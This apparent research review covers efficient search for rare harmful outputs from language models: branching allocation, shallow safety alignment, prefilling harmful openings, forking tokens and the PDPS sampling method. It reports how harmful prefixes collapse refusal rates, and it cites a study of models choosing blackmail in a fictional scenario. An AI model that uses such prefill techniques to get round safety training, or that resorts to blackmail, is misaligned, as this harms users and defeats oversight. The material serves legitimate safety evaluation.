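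This seems a good trade-off. Compared with independent sampling, the evaluator loses about three percentage points if the failures follow the refusal, and gains about 45 if they follow one rare opening. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is conservative, and that an evaluator with good information about where the failures lie can do better.

### Why uncertainty favours breadth

The calculations so far fix the failure rates in advance, but an evaluator has only beliefs about them. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated the rates as random quantities. He found that if they are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing does at least as well as random testing and can be up to k times as likely to find a failure, where k is the number of groups.

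A further argument, derived here, shows why equal allocation is best if the evaluator has the same beliefs about every branch and results from one branch give no information about the others. Each sample without a failure makes a high failure rate in that branch less plausible, so the next sample from it is less likely to fail. Moving a sample from a heavily tested branch to a lightly tested one therefore lowers the chance of finding no failures, until the branches' sample counts differ by at most one.

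Let m(n) be the chance that n samples from one branch all avoid failure, averaged over the evaluator's beliefs about h. If the search draws n_i samples from branch i, its chance of finding no failure is the product of the m(n_i). The logarithm of m(n) is convex in n, so it falls more and more slowly as n grows. For a fixed total number of samples, the product is therefore smallest when all the n_i are equal.

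Suppose the evaluator thinks each of the eleven openings has a 1% chance of being dangerous, with a failure rate of one half, and otherwise never fails. The first sample from an opening then fails with a probability of one in 200. After ten clean samples, the next one fails with a probability of only about one in 200,000. Drawing ten samples from each opening finds a failure with probability 10.5%, while independent sampling finds one with probability of about 1.5%, because it draws nearly all its samples from one opening, where ten clean samples would be enough to nearly rule out danger.

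Spreading over branches has no advantage if all the branches share one unknown failure rate, because a sample from any of them is then equally informative. Branches whose openings differ only in wording may come close to this, so ten versions of "Sure, here is" should probably count as one branch.

Evaluators usually start with different beliefs about different branches, and those beliefs often strengthen the case for breadth. Suppose they have drawn 1,000 plain samples from the example and seen no failures. About 990 samples followed the refusal opening, so its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Each rare opening has come up only about once, so it could still fail half the time.

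### When the likely branches look more dangerous

For some prompts the evaluator has good reason to expect the opposite pattern, in which more likely branches fail more often. For example, a model may usually answer a borderline medical question, and the danger may lie in a detail of the answer. Its rare openings might be refusals and requests for clarification, which are mostly harmless. Equal allocation then puts most of the samples into the harmless branches.

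Weaker evidence of danger in the likely branch calls for a mixture. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the likely opening has a failure rate of 1%, and otherwise it is safe. As before, each rare opening has a 1% chance of failing half the time. The chances of finding a failure with 110 samples are:

| Samples from the likely opening | Samples from each rare opening | Chance of finding a failure |
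|---|---|---|
| About 109 (independent sampling) | About 0.1 | 13.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 16.9% |
| 80 | 3 | 18.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 11.3% |

Equal allocation is now the worst of the four, but independent sampling is not the best. The best division comes from always sampling next from the branch most likely to produce a failure, given the evaluator's beliefs and the results so far. Under this rule, the evaluator draws two samples from each rare opening, then about 55 from the likely one, then a third from each rare opening, and the rest from the likely one. These figures depend entirely on the invented beliefs. Raising the 20% to 60%, for example, would move still more samples to the likely opening.

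Whether to spread tests evenly also depends on the size of the budget. According to Chen and colleagues, Li and Malaiya found that when removing defects from software, a small amount of testing should favour the frequently used parts of a program even more than ordinary use does, while extensive testing should be spread more evenly. *FailureScope* (2026), which looks for weaknesses of language models across clusters of tasks, reports a similar finding. With 25 tasks for 25 clusters, equal allocation gave each cluster about one task, too few to estimate its failure rate reliably, and it was essential to take account of cluster size. From 100 tasks upward, equal allocation was slightly better because it did not neglect the small clusters. These thresholds should not be carried over directly to branches of a response, because the clusters were groups of tasks and the aim was to estimate failure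 rates as well as find failures.

### What breadth costs in tokens

The same number of samples can use very different numbers of tokens, because responses from different branches can vary greatly in length. If a refusal takes 50 tokens and every other kind of answer takes 300, then 110 independent samples from the eleven-branch example use about 5,800 tokens, while ten samples per opening use 30,500. With 5,800 tokens, equal allocation can draw slightly fewer than two samples per opening. Its chance of finding the failures behind one rare opening then falls from 99.9% to a little under 75%, still far above the 5.4% for independent sampling.

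*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much effort the analysis behind a systematic software test can take before random testing becomes more efficient. Measured by expected failures, equal allocation is more efficient until each of its samples takes H/p times as much effort as an independent one, where H is the average failure rate over the branches and p is the failure probability. With one dangerous rare opening, H/p is about 91. When the failures follow the refusal, H/p is below one, so equal allocation would have to take less effort per sample than independent sampling to break even.

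A search can save tokens by sharing a prefix among several continuations, but a longer shared prefix leaves less room for the responses to vary. If ten 200-token responses share their first five tokens, the total falls only from 2,000 tokens to 1,955. Sharing the first 100 tokens reduces it to 1,100, but all ten responses then have the same first half. If a failure is no longer possible after that half, all ten continuations are wasted.

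The other saving comes from abandoning unpromising responses. Suppose full responses have L tokens, and the search stops after s tokens to decide which ones to finish. It finishes a fraction f of them. Of the responses that would have ended in failure, it keeps a fraction r. Each start costs s + f × (L − s) tokens on average and yields p × r expected failures. An independent sample costs L tokens and yields p. For the same number of tokens, the search therefore finds

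r × L / (s + f × (L − s))

times as many failures as independent sampling. This formula, also derived here, leaves out the cost of making the decision.

With L = 200, s = 20 and f = 0.1, a start uses 38 tokens on average. If the search keeps 80% of the would-be failures, it finds about 4.2 times as many failures per token as independent sampling. If it chooses openings at random, it keeps only 10% of the would-be failures and finds about half as many per token as independent sampling, because it has used tokens on openings it then discarded. The two methods find equally many per token when the search keeps 19%.

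Waiting longer may allow a better decision, but it uses more tokens. Deciding after 100 tokens raises the average to 110 tokens per start. Keeping 80% of the would-be failures then gives a gain of only about 1.5 times, and even a perfect decision would give at most 1.8 times.

Some failures show only near the end of a response, and for these r can be close to zero. A rule that abandons every response beginning with a refusal will never find one that refuses and then complies. The evaluator can limit this risk by finishing a random tenth of the responses that the rule would drop, which raises the average number of tokens per start from 38 to about 54. The gain on failures that the rule mostly keeps then falls from a factor of 4.2 to about 3. For failures that the rule always drops, the search finds a little over a third as many as independent sampling would, instead of none.

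## Where in a response do safe and harmful continuations part?

Branching widely at the start of a response helps only if some openings lead to harm more often than others, so its value depends on how early a response becomes likely to end in harm.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models, the same models before training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe even if training has changed little besides its opening words.

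They then measured how much training had changed the models at each position in a response. Another model supplied a harmful answer to each request, and Qi and colleagues fed these answers to the chat model and the base model one token at a time. At each position t, they compared the two models' next-token probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_t = Σ P_chat(w) × ln(P_chat(w) / P_base(w))

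The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens before position t. D_t is zero when the two models agree exactly. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D_t was much larger over the first few tokens than later, a pattern that Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

Shallow training lowers the branch probability q of harmful openings but leaves the failure rate h within those branches almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model never produces the first token of a harmful answer but would always complete the answer if given that token. Independent sampling would never find this failure, but a search that starts from that token would find it every time.

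They also measured h more directly, by starting responses with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows how often the result was harmful, for Llama-2-7B-Chat and for a version that they trained further to recover from bad openings:

| Tokens supplied | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

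Without a supplied opening, the original model almost never gave a harmful answer. A five-token opening produced most of the increase in harmful answers, and the next 35 tokens added only about 15 percentage points. This is a good reason to branch very early in a response from such a model. But the openings came from another model's answers, so the table doesn't show how often Llama would produce them on its own.

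Qi and colleagues suggest that training is shallow because the training data contain few examples of recovery. People seldom write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. A model that learns from ratings of its own responses soon stops producing harmful openings, so it gets no practice abandoning them.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer another explanation for this pattern. They argue that a base model that has begun a refusal can already continue it, so training has little to correct at later positions. They measured the probability that two base models gave to each token of refusals and harmful answers, and found that it rose sharply after the first few positions in both. Their proof assumes that the later tokens are nearly certain, but the measured probabilities were around 0.5, so the proof supports the explanation but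 does not establish it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to a weak training signal at later positions.

Later tests found the same weakness in newer models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. The researchers counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that changed the subject or gave a harmless answer counted as not refusing. The true rates of harmful answers could therefore be somewhat lower than these figures suggest.

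### What the clusters of harmful answers show

In plots by Hajra and colleagues, harmful responses mostly cluster apart from refusals. The plots are consistent with an early split but don't show where the split occurs, because each point is an average over a whole response. Two responses could share their first 50 tokens and still end up in different clusters.

Hajra and colleagues suggest that the overlap between clusters may come from how they represent responses, and expect better representations to separate the clusters more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They read models' activations partway through harmful and harmless conversations. The activations at the last token written were hard to tell apart. But when they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there, a simple classifier separated the two kinds of conversation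 with over 99.5% accuracy.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activations at the inserted marker separated harmful from harmless conversations better as responses grew longer, while immediately after the prompt the two kinds were still mixed. The best place to start a branch may therefore come before a classifier can reliably predict whether the branch will be harmful. Different conversations are also easier to separate than responses to a single prompt, because their topics differ too, so accuracy in a search could be considerably lower.

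### Finding the fork by resampling

KL divergence shows where training changed a model. An evaluator can find out which tokens change the outcome by generating new continuations from each position in a response. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to look for forking tokens, which are single tokens whose replacement with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome.

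At each position in a single response, they take up to ten possible next tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and generate 30 continuations from each token. A second model extracts the final answer from every continuation. Weighting these answers by probability gives a distribution of outcomes for each position. They then use a statistical model to compare the hypothesis that this distribution changes abruptly at least once along the response with the hypothesis that it never does.

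Bigelow and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 30 examples from each of seven tasks:

| Task | Responses with an abrupt change | Average chance of no switch |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 20% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 26% |
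| StoryCloze (short stories) | 7% | 27% |

The last column concerns the alternatives that the model did not take. At each position, the model may draw a token that leads to a clearly different distribution of outcomes. The chance of reaching the end without drawing such a token is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each position, so small risks at single tokens add up over a long response. (The paper's formula misplaces the subtraction, but the falling curves in the paper fit this definition.)

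In one HotpotQA response, the correct actress was the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote the wrong name. Almost every continuation after that gave the wrong answer. In a mathematics problem, the tokens where the likely answer changed were opening parentheses, which a reader would hardly expect to affect the result. Most of the abrupt changes in HotpotQA, GSM8K and AQuA came in the middle of responses. LastLetter had many near the beginning, and LastLetter, AQuA and MMLU had many near the end.

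None of these tasks tested refusal of harmful requests, so their results provide little evidence about where a refusing model's response becomes harmful. An evaluator can use the same method to study this by replacing the final answer with the judge's label, but the method uses about a million tokens for each response analysed.

### Why rare failures need unlikely tokens

With a judge's label as the outcome, the distribution at each prefix reduces to one number, the failure rate h. This rate must equal the average failure rate after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

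h(prefix) = Σ P(w) × h(prefix + w)

None of the terms in the sum can be larger than the total, so

P(w) ≤ h(prefix) / h(prefix + w)

This bound, derived here, means that a token that raises the failure rate 500-fold has a probability of at most one in 500. More generally, a single token can turn a very safe prefix into a dangerous one only if that token is unlikely.

Bigelow and colleagues' 5% cut-off makes sense for studying ordinary answers, but it would miss many rare failures. A token with a probability of at least 5% can raise the probability of failure at most 20-fold. If a prompt has a failure probability of 0.0001, a response would need at least three such tokens to reach a branch where half of the continuations fail. If a single token leads to that branch, its probability is at most one in 5,000, and a search with a 5% cut-off would never try it.

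Lowering the cut-off at every position would add an enormous number of branches. It is more practical to lower it only at a few positions where there is reason to expect safe and harmful continuations to diverge.

### Refusals that later turn into compliance

Some responses refuse and then provide what the user asked for. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a model declined to write a series of misleading posts, offered a sample with corrections, and then wrote the posts. Their refusal filter therefore checks for signs of compliance later in the text, such as code or practical steps, and removes the refusal label if it finds them.

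Such turns can easily fall outside the early part of the tree that a search covers. Lin and colleagues' system, BOA, tries tokens evenly only over the first 20 positions of a response and then follows the model's own probabilities. The average refusal from Llama 3.1 8B is about 23 tokens long, so the choice between stopping and adding an offer of help often comes just after BOA has switched to the model's probabilities.

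Lyu and colleagues found that a response can also turn harmful much later. When they inserted a short harmful passage into a refusal, the model could continue with harmful text even after a long stretch of refusing. The experiment shows that a branch starting late in a response can have a high failure rate, but it doesn't measure how often a model would enter that branch without the inserted passage.

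### Models with deeper safety training

Developers can train a model to recover from a harmful opening, which makes early branches less useful for finding failures. To produce the more robust model in the table above, Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests. They trained the model to refuse from the start half of the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They also sampled both models under varied decoding settings, which is closer to a broad search than supplying an opening is. Under these settings, the share of harmful results on the 330-request benchmark fell from 54.9% to 11.3% with the more robust model.

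The order of training examples can also affect how far into a response safety training has an effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training lowers the probability of each token in unsafe responses. With a staged order of examples, the average effect at token positions 20 to 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training, across three models.

Deeper training can still become less effective as a response gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to refuse partway through an answer. After being given 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time across four sets of requests, whereas the ordinary model almost never refused. This is a large improvement, but a search that goes deep enough can still find many harmful branches.

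Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to stay safe while its internal activations are disturbed, gave the strongest result. Lin and colleagues ran BOA on a model trained this way and found no failures under default decoding. With top-k set to 5, they found failures on three of 128 prompts (2.34%), while ordinary Llama 3.1 8B failed on over 90% of prompts with top-k sampling.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the training works at different depths in the generation tree. Their result clearly shows that unlikely openings need not be dangerous. The evidence about later positions is weaker, because BOA explores unlikely tokens most thoroughly near the start of a response and had only ten minutes per prompt.

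### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so it may be hard to tell from their first words whether they will comply. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports that the trained model's KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) examines a model that assesses a conversation before stating a decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. For such a model, branching only at the first token would miss much of the text in which the outcome is determined.

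In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for decisive sentences in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They generated 100 new continuations from each sentence and compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on the final answer than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

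When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, the calculations appeared most important. This can happen because a plan makes a calculation almost inevitable, but the forced answer changes only after the model has done the calculation. A search that waits for the forced answer to change may branch too late.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of each possible answer after every reasoning step. They found that a model typically switches from changing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. New branches started after that point are therefore unlikely to change the answer.

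Harmful decisions by agents may depend on planning too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which some models resort to blackmail. For each of four models, they collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. At first, every type of sentence seemed about equally important.

When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model often returned to the same idea later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Measured this way, planning sentences had the clearest effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. In a search, two branches with different wording at the fork may therefore still follow the same plan, so the search can be narrower than the number of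 branches suggests.

The source of the alternative text also matters. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had little effect on blackmail rates, whereas alternatives the model generated at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail. In the experiments with chat models, by contrast, openings from another model's harmful answers were very effective. At least in long reasoning, it seems better to sample many possible next sentences from the model and choose different ones than to write them by hand.

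Some wrong outcomes develop gradually, with no clear fork. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They copied progressively longer parts of the resulting reasoning into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 answers from each. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually over many sentences. If a harmful outcome develops this way, changing one sentence will have only a modest effect, and the search may have to branch several times along the same path.

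Changing an agent's action also changes what the agent sees afterwards. *ReplayRCA* (2026) handles this by restoring the environment to its exact state before a chosen step and replacing the action there. The agent then generates all later steps again, and the score is the share of replays in which it completes its task. The test concerns failed tasks, but the same procedure could measure harmful conduct. The evaluator must be able to restore the environment, which is much easier in a simulation than on a live website.

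### Choosing the branching points

For a chat model with ordinary refusal training, most branches should start within the first five to ten tokens. Qi and colleagues found that the failure rate rose little beyond that depth. The evaluator should also start some branches where a refusal normally ends, to catch responses that refuse and then comply. If the model has had recovery training, it makes sense to move part of the search to later positions, such as 50 and 100 tokens in.

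For reasoning models and agents, sentences and actions are more useful branching points than fixed token positions. The solutions studied by Bogdan and colleagues contained about 29 tokens per sentence, so branching by sentence leaves far fewer positions to consider than branching at every token. But sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of a 144-sentence solution would still take roughly 30 million tokens, if each new solution ends up about as long as the original. An evaluator can avoid generating most of these tokens by branching only at planning sentences, where the model reconsiders, and just before consequential actions.

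A small test on known failures can show whether these positions suit a particular model. Suppose an evaluator cuts a harmful 200-token response after 5, 20 and 100 tokens and generates 50 continuations from each prefix, which takes about 24,000 tokens. If half of the continuations from the five-token prefix fail, the opening largely determined the outcome. If hardly any fail even from the 100-token prefix, the decisive tokens came later, and more branches at the start would probably not help much.

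The evaluator should repeat this for several failures and keep some branches at other positions, because the failures found first tend to be the easiest to reach, and harder ones may begin elsewhere in the response.

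## Does it pay to start many responses and finish only a few?

If the opening of a response largely determines whether it ends in harm, an evaluator can generate many openings, compare them, and finish only a few. Hajra and colleagues designed Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS) to do this in several rounds. The method keeps openings that differ from one another, rather than predicting which are harmful, on the assumption that a varied set will contain something other than refusals.

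### How the rounds work

To return 16 responses to a prompt, PDPS starts 1,024 responses and stops each after 64 tokens. It selects 256 of these beginnings, extends them, selects again, and repeats this until 16 responses reach the maximum length of 512 tokens:

| Round | Responses extended | Tokens added to each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 16,384 |
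| 3 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

The whole schedule uses 94,208 tokens, about 70% of them in the first round. To return 64 responses, PDPS makes its last selection after the second round and extends the 64 remaining responses by 384 tokens each, bringing the total to 106,496 tokens.

PDPS continues each beginning in at most one way. If it selected at random in every round, it would therefore return 16 ordinary independent samples. Any real advantage over 16 independent samples in finding failures must come from the selection rule.

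### The selection rule

In each round, PDPS looks for the set of responses with the highest score

J = average quality + λ × average distance

The first average is taken over the responses in the set, and the second is taken over all pairs of those responses. The evaluator chooses the fixed weight λ.

The quality of a response is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens so far, which is their product raised to the power of one over the number of tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 have a product of 0.27 and a geometric mean of about 0.65. The geometric mean doesn't shrink just because a text gets longer, as the product does, so it works as a rough test of fluency. Refusals probably score well because safety training makes them likely.

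Hajra and colleagues chose not to use a judge's estimate of harmfulness as the quality measure, because the search would then miss the same kinds of failure as the judge.

PDPS measures the distance between two responses by averaging the model's last-layer activations over the tokens of each response and taking the angle between the two averages. This requires access to the model's internals. For a closed model, Hajra and colleagues suggest computing the distances with a separate open model, but they have not tested this.

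λ directly sets how much quality the selection will give up for variety. With λ = 2, a set whose average distance is 0.1 higher wins unless its average quality is more than 0.2 lower. Hajra and colleagues use λ = 64. Since quality always lies between 0 and 1, a gain of 1/64 in average distance then outweighs any possible loss of quality. If the angles are in radians, that is less than one degree.

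So PDPS, as tested, selects almost entirely for variety. This fits the results on Qwen2.5-7B, where the discovery rate rose with λ at first and then levelled off. Once distance dominates the score, raising λ further hardly changes which set is chosen.

Because the quality term is weak, PDPS can favor incoherent text, which is usually far from everything else. In the sample outputs that Hajra and colleagues print for one request, at least one PDPS response is partly nonsense.

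Comparing every possible set of 256 responses out of 1,024 would take far too long, so PDPS uses a greedy algorithm, which adds one response at a time and never reconsiders a choice. It starts with the highest-quality response, then repeatedly adds the one with the best combination of quality and total distance from the responses already in the set.

If the distances obey the triangle inequality (going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B), the greedy set's score J is at least half that of the best possible set. This guarantee covers a single round of selection. It doesn't ensure that the set contains any failures, because J doesn't measure harm.

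A high average distance also doesn't guarantee that a set covers many kinds of response. Four responses spaced evenly on a line from 0 to 1 have an average distance of 0.56. If two sit at 0 and two at 1, the average is 0.67, so the rule would select two pairs of duplicates over four different responses. The problem may be milder in practice, because real activations have thousands of dimensions and responses can be far apart in many more ways. A rule that rewarded each response's distance from its nearest neighbour in the set would avoid this problem.

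### Diverse beam search and Output Scouting

Hajra and colleagues compare PDPS with diverse beam search, a technique from 2016. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes, extends each with every promising next token, and again keeps only the most likely results. It tends to produce near-copies of one answer. Diverse beam search divides the prefixes into groups and lowers a token's score if another group has already used it at the same position.

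This makes the groups differ in wording, but not necessarily in meaning. For example, "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, but no" are both refusals, though they share no tokens. For one request, the harmful answers that Hajra and colleagues show from diverse beam search are mostly small variations on the same list of steps.

Raising the penalty for shared tokens from the default of 1 to 64 lowered the discovery rate for 64 responses from 22% to 14% on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench. Hajra and colleagues attributed the drop to empty responses. Only about 22 of the 64 responses contained any text at the default penalty, and only about 11 did at higher penalties. Diverse beam search is therefore a rather weak baseline in this test, because even at the default penalty, only about 22 responses with text were compared against 64.

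*Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024), an earlier method, is designed to cover a range of probabilities instead of a range of meanings. It draws each response at an auxiliary temperature that changes from one response to the next. It then computes how likely the response would have been at the model's normal temperature, using the same geometric mean of token probabilities that PDPS uses for quality.

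After a few responses, they fit a cubic curve that predicts this probability from the auxiliary temperature. Before each new response, they use the curve to choose a temperature that should bring the collected probabilities closer to a target distribution. The target can be uniform between 0 and 1 or favour low values.

Choosing the least likely token at every step can miss the least likely response, as a small example from Bell and Fonseca shows. The least likely first token has probability 0.1, and the least likely token after it has probability 0.3, so the response has probability 0.03. Another first token has probability 0.2 but can be followed by a token with probability 0.05, which gives a response with probability 0.01.

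The Output Scouting paper compared its method with ordinary sampling on two open models, using six yes-or-no questions to which "yes" would be a harmful answer, such as whether it is fine to ignore a court summons. Each test used 1,000 responses of at most 30 tokens, and the target distribution favoured low probabilities. Across the six questions, Output Scouting found 155 harmful answers from Llama-3-8B, compared with 27 from ordinary sampling. For Mistral-7B, the totals were 228 and 5.

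These gains are large, but ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.5, while the auxiliary temperature could reach 10. Bell and Fonseca did not compare their method with sampling at a fixed higher temperature, so it isn't clear how much the curve and the target distribution add. They discarded the unintelligible text that very high temperatures produced before the analysis.

Some of the harmful answers had a high geometric mean token probability, near 0.6, because only the first few tokens were unlikely and the rest were likely given those. Bell and Fonseca therefore recommend using half of the responses for a uniform target and half for one that favours low probabilities.

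### Results for equal numbers of finished responses

Hajra and colleagues tested PDPS on four models with 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. Each figure below is the average discovery rate over the four benchmarks:

| Model | Independent, 16 | Diverse beam, 16 | PDPS, 16 | Independent, 64 | Diverse beam, 64 | PDPS, 64 | Independent, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 20% | 86% | 43% | 39% | 91% | 88% |
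| Llama-2-13B | 48% | 30% | 82% | 77% | 38% | 99% | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 75% | 86% | 87% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 48% | 78% | 74% | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| Average | 45% | 43% | 83% | 70% | 61% | 96% | 97% |

With 64 finished responses, PDPS does almost as well as 1,024 complete independent samples. If it chose which responses to finish at random, it would do only as well as 64 independent samples, so the selection rule works.

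In a few cases, PDPS found failures on more requests than the full set of 1,024 samples did. On Llama-2-7B with AdvBench, it found them on 81% of requests, compared with 73% for the full set. PDPS finishes only some of its 1,024 beginnings, and finishing all of them would find at least as many failures, so the eight-point gap must come from chance or a difference in set-up. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the results therefore don't mean much.

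Hajra and colleagues added a fixed random suffix to every request to make the responses more varied. All three methods used these altered prompts, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the discovery rates may not hold for requests without the suffix. The suffix could also help explain why this study found failures in Qwen2.5-7B so much more often than Angell and colleagues did.

### Variety and retraining

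PDPS also found more varied failures. On Qwen2.5-7B, it beat both other methods on all nine measures of variety and all four benchmarks. One measure, the average cosine distance between harmful responses to the same request, is 0 when a separate language model represents the responses as identical in meaning. On AdvBench, this distance was 0.47 for PDPS, 0.31 for independent sampling and 0.24 for diverse beam search.

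On the other three models, independent sampling sometimes produced more variety in wording, but PDPS produced more variety in meaning. For example, in Qwen3-14B's harmful responses to AdvBench requests, 64% of two-word sequences were distinct with independent sampling, compared with 58% with PDPS. The cosine distance was 0.30 with independent sampling and 0.45 with PDPS.

PDPS selects for distance in meaning, so its higher score on a similar measure isn't surprising. The result is still useful because it holds with embedding models that weren't used for the selection. However, the averages include only requests with at least two harmful responses, so each method's average covers a somewhat different group of requests.

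This variety could explain why Hajra and colleagues got their best retraining results with failures from PDPS. They used reinforcement learning, with harmful responses as negative examples and refusals as positive ones. Retraining on PDPS failures cut the discovery rate for 64 independent samples from 75% to 24%. The rate fell to 36% with failures from independent sampling and to 41% with those from diverse beam search.

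PDPS usually finds more failures per request than independent sampling, so its training set was probably larger as well as more varied. The result for diverse beam search helps to separate the effects of size and variety. The starting rate of 75% matches Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench. If that was the model, diverse beam search had found failures on 88% of requests and independent sampling on 75%, yet training on the beam search failures worked less well. This suggests that variety is the better explanation, though a comparison using training sets of equal size would be much more convincing.

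### The same comparison with equal tokens

Comparing 16 responses from PDPS with 16 independent ones makes sense if people have to read every response. If the limit is computing time, the comparison is unfair to independent sampling. PDPS uses 94,208 tokens to return 16 responses, which is enough to generate 184 independent responses of 512 tokens each. Its schedule for returning 64 responses uses as many tokens as 208 independent ones.

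Hajra and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal token counts, but their results for 64 and 1,024 independent samples can be used to estimate one. In the table below, the lower end of each range assumes that the discovery rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The upper end assumes that the share of requests without a failure follows a power law between those two sample counts.

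| Model | PDPS, 16 responses | 184 independent (estimate) | PDPS, 64 responses | 208 independent (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 86% | 60–69% | 91% | 62–71% |
| Llama-2-13B | 82% | 86–96% | 99% | 87–97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 92–96% | 98% | 92–96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 83–92% | 98% | 84–93% |
| Average | 83% | 80–88% | 96% | 81–89% |

With 16 finished responses, PDPS loses most of its advantage over independent sampling. It still does much better on Llama-2-7B, but it probably does worse on the other three models. The measurements show this directly for Qwen2.5-7B, where 64 independent samples found failures on 87% of requests with about a third of the tokens PDPS needed to reach 86%.

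With 64 finished responses, PDPS remains ahead on all four models, although the margin is small where independent sampling already finds nearly everything. The schedule for 64 responses needs only 13% more tokens than the one for 16, because the first round uses most of the tokens in both. An evaluator who has already generated 1,024 beginnings should usually finish more than 16 of them.

The gain seems largest on models that rarely fail. On Qwen3-32B with AdvBench, PDPS with 64 responses found failures on 43% of requests. The same interpolation gives 32% to 36% for 208 independent samples. But completing all 1,024 samples found failures on 56% of requests, so here the selection rule missed a good part of the failures in the pool.

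An evaluator who wants many failures, not just one per prompt, can compare methods by failures per token. The 64-response schedule uses about 20% as many tokens as finishing all 1,024 responses. It therefore matches independent sampling on this measure if it keeps 20% of the beginnings that would have ended in failure, whereas random selection would keep about 6%.

The 16-response schedule has a break-even share of 18%, but its 16 responses can contain at most 16 failures. If a prompt's failure probability is above about 9%, the 184 independent samples will contain more than 16 failures on average, however well PDPS selects.

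### How response length changes the cost

These calculations assume that every response runs to 512 tokens, but many refusals are far shorter. A model that refuses in 50 tokens has finished before the first round of PDPS ends, so stopping early saves no tokens on its refusals.

If 99% of responses are 50-token refusals and the rest use all 512 tokens, an independent sample averages about 55 tokens. The first round of PDPS alone uses about 51,000 tokens, enough for about 940 complete independent samples. In the tests, 1,024 independent samples found about as many failures as PDPS with 64 responses and many more than PDPS with 16. In this situation, the only advantage of PDPS is that it leaves fewer responses to judge.

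If refusals are 200 tokens long, the 64-response schedule takes as much compute as roughly 430 to 520 independent samples, depending on how many of the kept responses are refusals. An evaluator can check this before choosing a method by sampling a few dozen responses and measuring their length.

PDPS saves a larger share of the computation when responses are longer. If the maximum is 4,096 tokens and all the additional length goes into the last round, the 64-response schedule uses as much computation as 82 independent full-length samples, or 8% of the computation for 1,024. Hajra and colleagues found that PDPS also took about 8% of the running time on Qwen3-14B. At 512 tokens, it took 29% of the time on that model, partly because small batches use the hardware less efficiently.

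The discovery results come from 512-token schedules, though. For longer responses, the evaluator may be less able to predict the ending from the first 64 or 128 tokens, particularly if the model reasons at length before it decides what to do. PDPS would then discard partial responses before their outcomes diverge, and it cannot restore them.

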